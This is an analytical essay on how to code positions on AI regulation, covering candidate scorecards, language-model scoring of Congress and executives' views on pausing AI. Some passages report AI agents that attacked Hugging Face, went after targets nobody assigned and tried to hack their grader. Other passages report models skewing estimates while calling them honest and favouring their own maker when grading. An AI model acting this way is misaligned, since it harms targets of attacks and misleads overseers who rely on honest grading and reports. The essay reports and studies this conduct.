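Coders can discuss cases they disagree on, though the most senior or stubborn coder may decide the outcome. In *An iterative expert survey approach for estimating parties' policy positions*, Gemenis proposes having a panel of expert coders work through repeated anonymous rounds, and tried this for a voting advice application in Germany. Anonymity should make it easier for coders to change their answers or stand by them. Any kappa should be calculated from the first round, because the coders no longer work independently after that.

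High agreement between coders wouldn't have prevented the complaints about Mathur's labels. Kappa measures how consistently coders apply a rule, so it can be high even when the rule is bad. Two people following the same rules might well both have put Min's remark about a revolution under "critical," and their agreement would have raised kappa.

### Traffic lights for candidates

Advocacy groups often publish their coding as red, yellow and green lights, which voters can take in at a glance. Two groups have used the same colors for quite different judgments about AI. The Center for AI Policy, which campaigned for AI safety laws, looked at candidates' websites in late August 2024 for its *Campaign AI Scorecard* (2024). The nonprofit Center for Humane Technology (2026) gives voters five questions to ask a candidate in its guide to the 2026 midterms, and describes what a green, yellow or red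 answer would be like.

| Color | 2024 scorecard | 2026 voter guide |
|---|---|---|
| Green | The website has at least one specific AI proposal | The candidate understands the problem, has workable solutions and puts the public interest first |
| Yellow | The website mentions AI but proposes nothing specific | The candidate is broadly aware of the problem but may not have a grasp of solutions |
| Red | The website doesn't mention AI | The candidate dismisses the problem and may be catering to the industry |

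A candidate whose website promises to repeal every state AI law so that companies can build faster would get a green light on the 2024 scorecard for having a specific proposal, but a voter using the 2026 guide would probably choose red. A candidate who says nothing about AI online but answers all five questions thoughtfully in person would get the opposite colors.

The 2024 colors are much easier to assign, because two coders would rarely disagree about whether a website mentions AI, while they could disagree about whether a proposal is specific. The Center for AI Policy said plainly that it wasn't approving or disapproving of anyone's position, but a voter who sees a red light next to a candidate's name is likely to take it as criticism of the candidate's views.

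The Center for AI Policy's *Stoplight Report* (2024) found that only four of 30 campaign websites had a clear position on AI, and most didn't mention it. The 30 names on its list include both vice-presidential candidates, who would normally share a website with their running mates, so there may have been only 28 separate websites. This hardly changes the finding. The more important limit is that the scorecard covered only websites, so a senator could have sponsored several AI bills and still received a red light.

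The same group also sent a questionnaire to the campaigns in some notable races, which it called a small pilot, and used the answers to endorse two candidates (Center for AI Policy, *Congressional Endorsements for Election 2024*, 2024). They were Caroline Gleich, a Senate candidate in Utah, and Tom Kean Jr., a New Jersey congressman who wrote that Congress should help set minimum cybersecurity standards for companies. A questionnaire can get answers on propositions that a candidate has never addressed in public, but it covers only the campaigns that reply. Smartvote gets a far higher response rate, about 85 percent of candidates, probably because up to a fifth of Swiss voters use it and candidates without a profile could lose votes.

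Whoever writes the questions also influences the result. In the Swiss data, Berdoz and colleagues found that choosing the questions most favorable to a party could raise its share of recommendations by up to 261 percent. The 2026 voter guide's questions cover topics such as job losses, harmful products and children's use of chatbots. A candidate could do well on all of these and still oppose any limit on superintelligence, or do badly and still support a ban.

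In the 2026 guide, each voter codes the answers. Two people could hear the same answer at a town hall and choose different colors, and nobody would compare their choices. Voters also have to judge motives to use the red category. A candidate may sincerely think that people exaggerate the harms of AI, but the guide's wording encourages voters to suspect that the industry is behind that view.

Candidates can prepare for the questions, too. Center for Humane Technology's *Voter Guide* (2026) comes with a separate guide for campaigns, with strategies for talking about AI in a way that connects with people. The group wants candidates to adopt better policies, and some may. It also observes that politicians who were warmer toward AI in 2024 and 2025 have begun to adjust their messages and proposals as public opinion turns against the technology. A voter who hears a green answer can't easily tell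 whether the candidate has changed their plans or only their wording.

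## Sorting with language models

Sorting members of Congress by hand means reading hundreds of speeches, press releases and bills. *What Washington Says About AGI*, a January 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, used two language models to do this reading for every sitting member, at a cost of about $300.

### Scoring every member of Congress

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model from Anthropic, first searched the web for each member's public statements on AI and produced a file of quotations and notes. The quotations were supposed to be the member's real words, unlike the output of YouCongress's abandoned digital twins. GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, then scored each member from 0 to 100 on how seriously they take AGI ("AGI-pilled," in the post's slang), how worried they are about existential risk, and how much they focus on competition with China. The author plotted these scores against each member's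 ideology rating from the website GovTrack.

The instructions for the risk score reserved the top of the scale for someone who thinks AI endangers humanity and not just the United States, which keeps fear of Chinese AI from counting as fear of AI itself. The China scale had three anchors:

| Score | What it means |
|---|---|
| 0 | The member doesn't mention China when discussing AI, or doesn't think relations with China are relevant |
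| 50 | The member cites relations with China, but has other motives too |
| 100 | Relations with China are the member's only motive, and the member calls an AI race with China a serious concern |

The bottom anchor covers both people who never mentioned China and people who considered the rivalry and dismissed it. The top anchor has two conditions, so a member who cares only about China but thinks America is comfortably ahead doesn't fit anywhere. The author notes that the China scores had a strange distribution, which the anchors may partly explain.

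The author excluded the 151 members without substantial quotations from every plot. Roughly 20 of the remaining 380 or so took AGI seriously. The post names 21: ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Bernie Sanders. AGI scores showed no obvious split by ideology. The risk scores looked mostly like noise, except that Democrats made up the majority of the most worried members. Most members who discussed AI were thinking about China, and the most conservative were the most likely to care only about China.

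The author also suspected that both ends of the political spectrum worry more than the middle, but admitted that the plot only looks like a U "if you squint at it." A commenter on *What Washington Says About AGI* argued that because Congress has few moderates, the handful of very worried members would mostly sit toward the edges even if ideology had nothing to do with worry.

The author checked every quotation printed in the post and many of those in the data file, and found very few inventions and at least one minor mistake. But a real quotation can still be poor evidence for a label. The post prints a quotation for 20 of the 21 members, and only three of the 20 mention AGI by name. Representative Eric Burlison's says that AI will probably be among the most consequential technologies of the century, which many people believe without expecting AGI. For Dan Crenshaw, the post only notes that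 he appeared on a podcast with Eliezer Yudkowsky in 2023. Other members describe AGI without using the term. Brad Sherman, for example, expects a new species more intelligent than people, and cites what happened to the Neanderthals. The data file contains more material on each member, but a strict coder using only the post would leave several of the 21 unlabeled.

The search may also have missed people. Neal Dunn, a Florida Republican, asked about an Anthropic paper on Claude at the June 2025 House hearing, according to the account thezvi reproduces. Dunn isn't among the 21, although Raja Krishnamoorthi, Jill Tokuda and Nathaniel Moran, who spoke at the same hearing, are. One question is weak evidence, but by the post's own account, Tokuda's inclusion also rests on very little.

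Any such list also goes out of date. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, isn't on it either. Bloomberg Government's *AI Oversight Should Keep Up With Latest Models, GOP Senator Says* (2026) reports that by June he was urging the Trump administration to plan for AI that improves itself without human intervention. Sorting with a language model makes the list easier to update, because anyone can repeat the whole exercise for another $300. The author published the code and the quotations, and suggested that rerunning only the scoring with more detailed rules might give much more useful results.

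### Averaging over possible answers

One commenter asked how the author had calibrated the AGI scores, because models have historically been bad at rating things on a numerical scale. The author replied that the scores contained some noise but much more signal, partly because of how the program read them.

A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, called a token, and then choosing one. When the next token is a score, a program can read the probabilities themselves and take their average. Suppose GPT-4o puts 60 percent on a score of 90 and 40 percent on a score of 30:

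0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 30 = 54 + 12 = 66

If the program took the most likely answer, the member would score 90. If it picked an answer at random according to the probabilities, the member would score 90 on about six runs in ten and 30 on the others. Averaging gives 66 every time and also reflects small changes in the probabilities. If a new quotation moved them to 55 and 45 percent, the average would drop to 63, while the most likely answer would still be 90.

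The disadvantage is that an average score of 66 may not match anyone's actual view. Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, told Reuters in September that talk of human extinction was "over the top," but he also warned that swarms of AI agents might take over a banking system, a water system or a hospital (The Straits Times, *'I'm not a doomer'*). A model might score him low on existential risk for the first remark or high for the second, and the average would hide the conflict. Publishing the two most likely scores beside the average would help readers see it.

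The probabilities also don't measure how good the evidence is. A model can assign 95 percent probability to the wrong score, and the average will then be very close to that score.

### Tests against people and votes

Most of the confidence in language models as coders comes from studies from 2023 and 2024. In *Positioning Political Texts with Large Language Models by Asking and Averaging*, Le Mens and Gallego (2024) gave several models tweets by members of Congress and asked them to score each one from 0 (extremely left) to 100 (extremely right), or "NA" if it had no political content. They placed each senator by averaging the scores of 100 of that senator's tweets. They did the same with the sentences of 18 British party manifestos, and with 36 speeches that members of the European Parliament gave in ten languages about a subsidy proposal.

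The best models' placements correlated above 0.90 with experts' coding of the manifestos, paid online raters' scores for the tweets and speeches, and the senators' roll-call votes. The match with the votes is the most impressive, because votes record what senators did and don't depend on anyone's reading of a text. The models also separated members of the same party from one another, so they weren't just guessing the party. On single tweets, the best models were about as accurate as the average of four human raters. Scoring 900 tweets cost $1.50 with the most expensive model, compared with £1,626 for human raters.

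GPT-4o, the January study's scorer, was one of the best models in these tests. But its task in that study was harder in several ways. Left and right are among the most familiar categories in politics, while "AGI-pilled" is recent slang. Le Mens and Gallego also chose the texts themselves, so their correlations don't measure the effect of a model's web search missing a speech. And their averages combined many statements by the same person, which lets mistakes about individual statements cancel out. Averaging over token probabilities can't cancel mistakes this way, because it adds no new statements.

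A correlation also measures whether the model ranks people correctly, not whether its scores are at the right level. The count of "roughly 20 members" depends on that level. If GPT-4o scored every member 20 points too high, the correlation with a perfect coder would still be 1, but far more members would pass any fixed cutoff for taking AGI seriously.

A test on company reports is more useful for judging how well models label rare positions. *The AI Risk Observatory* (Jaworski and Sutton, 2026) used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to label passages about AI in the annual reports of British listed companies, and compared 474 of the labels with a person's. It reports that the model found 97% of the passages describing AI as a risk (its recall), and that 82% of the passages it labelled this way were labelled correctly (its precision). For passages about a company's own use of AI, recall was also 97%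 but precision was only 57%, so 43% of those labels were wrong.

The model did worst on the rarest category, labeling 40 of the 474 passages as reporting actual harm from AI when none of them did. Jaworski and Sutton therefore read every passage with that label in the whole collection, and found harm in just seven of 9,821 reports. Calls for a permanent ban on superintelligence are also rare in Congress, so a collector who uses a model to find them should have a person read every one it finds, which won't take long.

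The model probably performs worse than even these figures indicate. Only one person did the human coding, and the researchers rechecked only the cases where that person and the model disagreed, so they missed any mistake that both had made.

### Several models as a panel

If one model is unreliable, a collector can use several. *The Model as One Rater Among Several* (Gara, 2026) treats each model like one respondent in an expert survey, whose opinion counts only alongside the others'. Nine models from eight laboratories scored political parties in the Middle East and North Africa from −10 to +10 on subjects such as economic policy and the role of religion in the state. None saw the others' scores, and their agreement was high, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.86.

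Agreement between models, like agreement between human coders, shows only that they are consistent. Gara points out that the models learned from overlapping text, so they may share a mistake, and that no statistic calculated from their own answers can reveal it. Only outside evidence can, and the panel of human experts that would provide it is still being planned.

A high agreement figure does not rule out large errors in the data. In the paper's first version, a data import error attached 154 of GPT's 961 ratings, about a sixth, to the wrong parties. Correcting this moved one version of the agreement figure only from 0.86 to 0.87.

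Two of the models first scored the parties with only the names of each scale's two ends, and later with full written definitions. The scores moved by 1.8 points on average, and about one in five moved by three points or more. One model had placed Israel's Likud party at +4 on liberal democracy, apparently because it takes part in elections, but gave it −3 once the definition specified how a party uses power. The average gap between the two models narrowed from 2.81 points to 2.50. Model coders need a codebook for much the same reason human coders do, although the smaller gap alone doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate.

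In a pilot, Gara also had one model rescore the parties directly from cited documents. This changed its placements more than switching to a different model did, which suggests that a study of Congress should check the search before the choice of scoring model.

The panel's widest disagreement concerned Hayat Tahrir al-Sham, the armed group that overthrew the Syrian government and now runs the country. Asked for its stance toward the regime, five models answered −9 or −10 and four answered between +7 and +8. The answers agreed on the facts but differed on what "the regime" meant. The first five models took it to mean the government the group had overthrown, and the other four the one it now leads. The mean of the nine scores is about −2, which suggests mild opposition and matches neither reading. The median is −9, but it would jump to about +7 if one of the first five models switched to the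 other reading. Gara marks such cases as contested and publishes a range. The paper also leaves a score blank when a question doesn't apply to a party, whereas a 0 on the January study's China scale doesn't show whether the question applied.

### A model's own preferences

Human coders can let their politics affect their judgment, and models can do something similar. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) asked models for estimates and changed one detail that shouldn't matter. In one test, the user asks how many spots all living giraffes have in total and mentions a bet. If the estimate falls on one side of a threshold, money goes to a good cause, and otherwise it goes to a bad one. Most of the models shifted their estimates toward the side that sent money to the good cause.

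In one example, the good cause would benefit only if the estimate was below 40 million. Claude Opus 4.6 first estimated 54 million, then revised the figure down to 36 million while repeatedly describing its estimates as honest. A sensible explanation from a model used to score statements is therefore not proof that the score is fair.

Some of the preferences concerned AI companies. When a user considering investing in an AI company asked how likely the AI bubble was to burst, Claude models gave lower probabilities if the company was Anthropic than if it was OpenAI. OpenAI's models showed no such bias, and one of Google's was slightly biased against Google. In a test closer to coding, the researchers asked AI agents to grade answers that had all come from the same model but were labeled with the names of different ones. Anthropic's Claude Code gave higher grades to answers labeled as Claude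 Opus 3's than to those labeled as GPT-4o's, and OpenAI's Codex did the reverse on one of two datasets. When the agents were told to grade fairly, Claude Code no longer showed the bias, but Codex still did.

Betley and colleagues caution that many of these effects are small, that they built most of the tests by trying them on Claude first, and that the results don't rank the models fairly. They didn't test the coding of politicians, but the January study relied on Claude to find and summarize what politicians think about AI, and Claude's maker, Anthropic, has an interest in who wins elections. Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a nonprofit that advocates AI safety and transparency and has ties to three political spending groups, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026).

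A collector can check for bias with the researchers' own method, in which the model scores the same quotation under a Democrat's name, under a Republican's and with no name. If the scores differ, the name is influencing them. The collector can then remove names from the scoring stage, though not from the search stage. Using models from several companies also helps offset a model's bias toward its own maker, since each would favor a different company, but it wouldn't help with a bias that all the models share.

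### Senator Ricketts and "AI safety"

The January post lists Pete Ricketts, a Nebraska Republican, as taking AGI seriously but "not safety-pilled," because he is concerned only about losing the AI race to China. According to the quotation beneath his name, the finish line in that race may be AGI. But Urwin calls Ricketts "an outspoken advocate of AI safety" in *These Super PACs Are Plotting an AI Regulation Showdown in 2026*.

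Campaign spending seems to support the second description. Defending Our Values, one of the groups tied to Public First Action, spent $262,625 backing Ricketts in the Republican primary, according to Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker*, which labels the group "Pro-safety." He won the primary and the general election.

Senator Pete Ricketts's own statements are mostly about China. In December 2025 he and Chris Coons, a Delaware Democrat, introduced a bill to deny China and other adversaries licenses for advanced AI chips for at least 30 months. "Denying Beijing access to these AI chips is essential to our national security," he said in *Ricketts, Coons Introduce SAFE Chips Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025). In June he promoted a second bill, to keep adversaries from buying the machines that make chips. He warned in *Ricketts on Combatting Communist China in the AI Race*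 (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) of a world in which China dominates AI. Neither press release mentions AI escaping human control.

Senator Pete Ricketts wants fewer obstacles for American companies. At an AI exhibition in Washington, he argued against rules that would keep other countries from adopting American AI, and for unleashing "the power of free enterprise" (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts at AI+ Expo*). In a letter he led to the commerce secretary, he and his colleagues asked the administration to limit adversaries' chances to develop frontier AI and to let American companies compete quickly abroad (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, *Ricketts, Colleagues Call for a Stable Regulatory Environment*).

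The models' description of Ricketts's priorities therefore fits his words well. He could still count as an advocate of AI safety if the term includes keeping powerful chips away from hostile governments, as some people use it. Senator Andy Kim, a New Jersey Democrat who co-sponsored the first bill, called such controls "guardrails," a word others also use for limits on AI companies at home. When Axios reported on the advertisements for Ricketts, the position it mentioned was his support for restricting adversaries' access to chips. As with the Syrian group, people can agree on what he has done and still choose opposite labels because they define the term differently.

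"Not safety-pilled" is a poor way to record this, though, because it sounds as if Ricketts had considered the risk of losing control and rejected it. A better record would mark him "for" denying advanced chips to China and leave blank the entries on a pause, a ban on superintelligence and concern about loss of control. The advertising money belongs in a separate note. It shows that a group campaigning for AI safeguards wanted him in the Senate, but the group might have had several reasons.

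### Two studies of Congress

The January study found no party split on AGI, while Mathur, who sorted statements by hand for NOTUS, found a sharp one on AI. Both findings can be right because they concern different questions.

| | *What Washington Says About AGI* | NOTUS |
|---|---|---|
| Question | How seriously does the member take AGI? | Is the member critical of AI, positive or mixed? |
| Coder | Two language models | One journalist |
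| Members sorted | About 380 | 256 |
| Result by party | No obvious split | Nearly 70 percent of Republicans positive, nearly 60 percent of Democrats critical |

The first question is about what a member thinks AI will become, and the second is about whether the member likes it. Krishnamoorthi, who announced a bill to make AGI safe, would count as critical under Mathur's rules. A Republican who expects AGI just as firmly, but wants to cut regulation so that America gets there before China, would count as positive. Both would score high on AGI. A senator can also be critical of AI without thinking about AGI, as Ron Wyden was when he warned about privacy.

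The January study lists ten members from each party who take AGI seriously, but the parties differ on safety. The post describes every Democrat on the list except Elissa Slotkin of Michigan as at least somewhat concerned about safety. Only four of the ten Republicans get a similar description, and one of those, Crenshaw, is a "maybe." Most of the other Republicans are on the list because they want to win the race with China. The group is small and the labels are rough, but the party difference is in the same direction as the one Mathur found.

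The finding that the parties are not split on AGI is also weaker than it sounds. The author judged it from a plot, and few members of either party had said anything that took AGI seriously. If nearly everyone scores low, the parties will look alike whatever their members think privately. The result also describes January, before OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face in July.

Some members are hard to place in either study. Bruce Westerman, an Arkansas Republican, said that humankind might have been better off never discovering AI, but that "the cat's out of the bag" and the question now is who wins the race. The January post counts him among those who take AGI seriously and describes him as mostly focused on winning. Mathur's rules could class him as critical because of the first half of the remark or positive because of the second. It is unclear from the remark whether he would vote for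 a pause if he thought China would stop too.

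## Positions against a pause or a ban

Bruce Westerman's remark leaves it unclear whether he would object to any pause or only to one that China ignored. Among other opponents, some want the benefits of AI as soon as possible, some fear that China would get ahead, some trust careful companies to build AI, and some doubt that today's methods will ever produce superintelligence. One person can hold several of these views, but each depends on different facts, so evidence that changed one opponent's mind might not matter to another.

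### Building first

Jensen Huang told AI companies in September 2026 to "run as fast as you can." According to Mint's *Huang and Zuckerberg back AI safety without a slowdown*, he called the choice between speed and safety a false one and thought market forces made new laws largely unnecessary. He added that a company should stop and "make sure you get it right" if its product seemed out of control. Huang therefore opposes an industry-wide pause but accepts that a single company may need to pause its own work.

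Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, also thinks the industry doesn't need a slowdown, as Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Mark Zuckerberg says AI doesn't need an industry-wide slowdown* (2026). He expects customers to choose AI they can trust and points out that companies risk "significant liability if their models cause harm." He says Meta delayed its Muse models over safety and security concerns simply because that was the right thing to do.

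The case for speed starts with the benefits that delay would hold back. *A Compilation of Tech Executives' Statements on AI Existential Risk*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, covers what executives said about extinction between 2015 and 2024. It quotes Zuckerberg arguing in 2016 that AI would prevent car accidents and help doctors, and that blocking it was "probably one of the worst things you can do." Zuckerberg thought safety could come later, noting that "people developed planes first and then took care of flight safety."

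Suppose, as a rough estimate, that having advanced AI a year sooner would save 20 million of the roughly 60 million people who die each year, or 0.25 percent of the world's 8 billion people. A one-year delay would still save lives on balance if it cut the chance of extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points, even without counting future generations. People who oppose a delay because of AI's benefits therefore also have to believe that the risk is tiny or that a delay would do almost nothing to reduce it.

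Huang took the first view when he told the New Yorker in 2023 that he had never worried about the technology. Mindplex's *The misguided crusade against superintelligence* (2025), an essay against the Future of Life Institute's call for a prohibition, takes the second. It argues that a Western ban would move research to China, rogue states and criminal groups, so that "only outlaws will develop it," and that the only protection against a bad superintelligence is a good one. The essayist also considers creating superintelligent "mind children" to be "our cosmic destiny and duty," which would be a reason to build them even if people gained nothing.

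Another worry is that limits would protect the leading companies. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, supports independent evaluations but opposes limits that the leading labs negotiate. "Preserving a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective," he wrote, according to Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026). This is a better argument against expensive compliance rules, which large companies can afford more easily, than against a pause. A pause on models more capable than today's best would stop the leaders first and let their rivals catch up.

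Zuckerberg's comparison with aircraft has a more serious problem. Engineers learn from a plane crash because the damage is limited and people are left to study the wreckage. If people lost control of a sufficiently powerful AI, they might not get a second attempt. Liability doesn't solve this, since a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Supporters of fast development can reply that failures have been small so far and that companies have fixed them, as OpenAI tried to do after its models attacked Hugging Face. That is a reasonable argument for tolerating small failures only if they reliably come before large ones.

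### The race with China

Donald Trump said at the White House on September 29, 2026, that "whoever wins super intelligence wins" and that he didn't expect there to be a second place, according to IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*.

People who oppose a pause because of competition with China usually expect the first country with AGI to use it for AI research and pull further ahead. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said at Harvard in November 2024 that being first could bring "a very, very profound advantage," because even a lead of a few months could grow. They argue that the winner would have a lasting military and economic edge, and that a pause would give China time to gain that edge.

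That same month, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a program to reach AGI first, modeled on the Manhattan Project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios that the government would probably work through contracts with AI companies, as it had with industry for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. He wanted the country to assume that China could surprise it at any time. The vice chair, Randall Schriver, wasn't troubled by the lack of regulation and worried more that America would be "complacent and asleep at the switch."

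The Trump administration has a similar aim. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's call for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance." AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that on September 13, 2026, he accepted some regulation without giving details and said that winning would itself help with the risks. Republic World's *‘Goodbye AI, Hello Super Intelligence’* reports that he told the United Nations later that month, "We reject the globalist scheme to control AI."

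Trump has also supported some safeguards short of a pause. On September 29 he and six technology executives, including Huang, Zuckerberg and Dario Amodei, signed an accord under which companies set up internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the process. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* notes that the accord isn't legally enforceable. When a reporter asked whether it was binding, Trump answered, "I think it's morally binding, yeah," according to Roll Call's *Press Gaggle* (2026). Two weeks later he told a rally in Arizona that superintelligence could become "too super" and needed watching, as 1news.az's *Trump calls for keeping an eye on AI* reports.

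Trump also ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use. A search of government documents for "superintelligence" will now return ordinary AI programs, and an official quoted as supporting "super intelligence" may not be referring to AI far more capable than people.

When the Axios interviewer asked Kuiken about the danger that humans could lose control of AGI, he agreed that there were risks but said he would "take American democracy over the Chinese government any day of the week." That is a good answer to the question of which country should control AGI, but it doesn't address the possibility that neither country can.

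Asianet Newsable quotes the investor Gene Munster, who cites the "Prisoner's Dilemma" to explain why AI companies won't slow down. The same reasoning applies to countries. The invented numbers below show how good each outcome would be for America, and China's numbers are the same with the roles reversed.

| | China slows | China races |
|---|---|---|
| America slows | 3 | 1 |
| America races | 4 | 2 |

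Whatever China does, America does better by racing. It gets 4 instead of 3 if China slows down, and 2 instead of 1 if China races. China reasons the same way, so both race and get 2, though both would have preferred the 3 they could have had by slowing down together. Now suppose that any race has an even chance of ending in AI that nobody controls, which is worth nothing to either side. This halves every number except the 3. Racing while China slows down is now worth 2 instead of 4, so America would rather slow down too and get 3, as long as it can be sure that China will slow down. If China races, America still does better by racing, with 1 instead of 0.5.

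The argument for racing is much stronger against a pause by America alone than against an agreement that each side can check. Supporters of the race can reply that no such agreement would be reliable, and that a lead gives America time to be careful later. The second reply is less convincing because Trump already claims America is ahead "by a lot" and still refuses to slow down.

### Warning of catastrophe and building anyway

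Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, thinks AI could cause a catastrophe, but in November 2026 he still considered "stopping or pausing AI development" to be "both infeasible and undesirable." *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) gives three reasons: authoritarian states must not build AI first, its benefits are great, and he believes developers can make it safe. He writes that Anthropic would stop building AI if it no longer believed developers could make it safe.

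Amodei first argues that the risk depends on how carefully developers train and test their models, and on whether they hold back a model that looks dangerous. Since several companies can build powerful AI, a careful one can improve the others through what he calls a "Race to the Top." It can publish safety techniques for rivals to copy and compete for staff who care about safety. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down. He says those companies then become much more interested in the practice.

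Amodei had called for a slower pace in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) explains that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors and that the Hugging Face attack had alarmed him. He feared that within six to 12 months, a more capable group of agents misbehaving in a similar way could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers. His plan had three steps: give outside evaluators the same access as employees, have companies in democracies agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and seek coordination with authoritarian governments.

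Amodei thinks the pause that the 2023 letter asked for would have achieved little because the models of the time were too weak for studying the dangers of advanced AI. He compares this to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers today's models much better subjects, so he thinks an extra year or two spent on alignment, the work of making AI behave as people intend, could greatly reduce the risk.

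Sam Altman and Demis Hassabis supported the proposal. Altman added, "When we talk about 'pacing', we do not mean 'stopping'" (Asianet Newsable's *Slow Down AI?*). But OpenAI had stopped training GPT-6 Astra for a little over two weeks before the model's limited release, and the company's largest planned training run was reportedly on hold (The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*). Hassabis said that "the direction is correct" but that the details needed work (The Business Times' *Anthropic CEO urges slower AI development as Altman, Musk rally behind call*).

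These views are hard to code. Amodei opposes a general pause, but the November essay proposes laws with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement," which could halt one kind of development. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Boss Calls For AI Slowdown, Altman And Musk Agree* (2026), an AFP report, describes a June statement from Anthropic as a call to "slow or suspend" development. A collector should mark Amodei "for" binding regulation and "against" a general pause, and record the speed limits as a separate proposition.

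Some evidence suggests that a careful company can influence others. OpenAI promised to accept similar evaluators on the day Amodei published his plan, and the White House accord also called for outside scrutiny. Earlier in the year, Anthropic limited the release of Mythos because of the model's hacking abilities, which is the kind of commercial sacrifice the argument requires.

Influence over others is a reason to be careful, but it doesn't necessarily justify being ahead. Amodei admits that leading speeds up the whole field, and says in a footnote that the Race to the Top also works, though less powerfully, for a company that isn't in front. The case for leading depends on whether the extra influence outweighs the extra speed, and Amodei measures neither. In February, Anthropic also dropped its own commitment to pause. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had moved there from OpenAI because Anthropic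 seemed more cautious, resigned in September and said that neither company was acting responsibly.

Dave Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, objects to the choice of leader. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), he agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning the competition and preparing to sell shares. Asianet Newsable reports that David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, told Anthropic and OpenAI that if they wanted to avoid superintelligence, they could simply agree not to build it.

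Amodei answers both that a company acting alone can't control the pace. He wants governments to require outside evaluators at every leading company and to grant antitrust exemptions so that companies can coordinate. He also wants to keep China behind by restricting advanced chips and protecting models against theft, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*. This is a fair answer to Karpf, because a law wouldn't leave the pace to Anthropic, but it's a weaker answer to Sacks. If the two companies really are ahead of all others, stopping together would gain some time even if China didn't join them, though it might be only a few months.

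### Doubts about language models

Yann LeCun thinks the argument starts from a mistake about what current AI can become. At a conference in July, he explained why he considers language models a dead end and why he had left Meta to develop "world models" (Dina, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*, 2026). World models learn how the physical world works instead of learning mainly from text.

The Vietnamese site Kiến Thức sets out his reasoning with numbers in Kiến Thức's *Bố già AI” bác bỏ khả năng AI thông minh*. A large language model might train on 20 trillion tokens of text. At about three bytes each, that comes to 60 terabytes. A four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and takes in about two megabytes of visual data per second:

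16,000 hours × 3,600 seconds × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes

The site rounds this to nearly 100 terabytes. Either way, a small child has seen at least as much data as a leading model has read, and has learned from it how objects move and what causes what. LeCun concludes that adding more text and computing power won't produce human-like intelligence.

The comparison shows that children learn from a rich source of data that text lacks, but not that a model needs the same source. Bytes are a poor measure of what there is to learn, since by this method an hour spent looking at a blank wall supplies 7.2 gigabytes.

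LeCun's view faced a hard test in November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had completed with Anthropic's Claude. Elon Musk declared that superintelligence had arrived. On November 22, LeCun replied that there was still no "level-5 autonomous driving" (a car that can drive itself anywhere a person could), though most 17-year-olds can learn to drive in 20 hours. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training. NDTV's *AI's Mathematical Feat Sparks Superintelligence Debate Between Elon Musk, AI 'Godfather'* (2026) also quotes people who answered that driverless cars already carry passengers and that the 17-year-old has had 17 years of training.

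LeCun is right that one proof, even of this theorem, doesn't show that AI exceeds people at essentially all intellectual tasks. But his examples are mostly about moving through the physical world. The Riemann proof makes it very hard to maintain that language models can't do the most difficult intellectual work, whatever their limits at driving. Language models may also lead to superintelligence without becoming superintelligent themselves, since one that is good enough at AI research could help invent the method LeCun thinks is missing.

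LeCun is also confident about safety. When asked about the Hugging Face attack in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (Forlini, 2026), he said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and blamed badly designed test environments. According to Amodei, the same agents attacked targets that nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. LeCun may be right that better engineering would have prevented the attack, but OpenAI, one of the most experienced AI developers in the world, didn't prevent it.

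LeCun thinks human-level AI is possible, but not through language models. If his own company's approach worked, the question of whether to pause would come up again, and his doubts about language models wouldn't help answer it.

### AI labs and the largest technology companies

Lovely's compilation shows a fairly clear divide up to 2024 between the people running specialized AI companies, who talked about catastrophe, and the heads of the largest technology companies, who usually played it down. The divide is less clear in the statements of September 2026.

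| Executive | Earlier statements | September 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Satya Nadella, Microsoft | "Not at all worried about AGI showing up" (2023) | Supports "deliberate pacing" |
| Mark Zuckerberg, Meta | Fear of an AI takeover is "more hysterical" than valid (2016) | Sees no need for an industry-wide slowdown |
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | AI is "no different than how microwaves work" (2023) | "Run as fast as you can" |
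| Sam Altman, OpenAI | Superhuman AI is "probably the greatest threat" to humanity's existence (2015); "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct" (2023) | "We need to pace the frontier" |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10 to 25 percent chance of catastrophe (2023); "the last thing we wanna do is slow down" (2024) | "We must slow the pace" |

The older statements weren't all alike. Jeff Bezos of Amazon called fear of an AI overlord "overhyped" in 2018, but Google's Sundar Pichai told an interviewer in 2023 that one downside of AI was "that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing." Even Nadella said that year that runaway AI would be "a real problem" if it happened. Huang thought no AI should be able to learn without a human involved.

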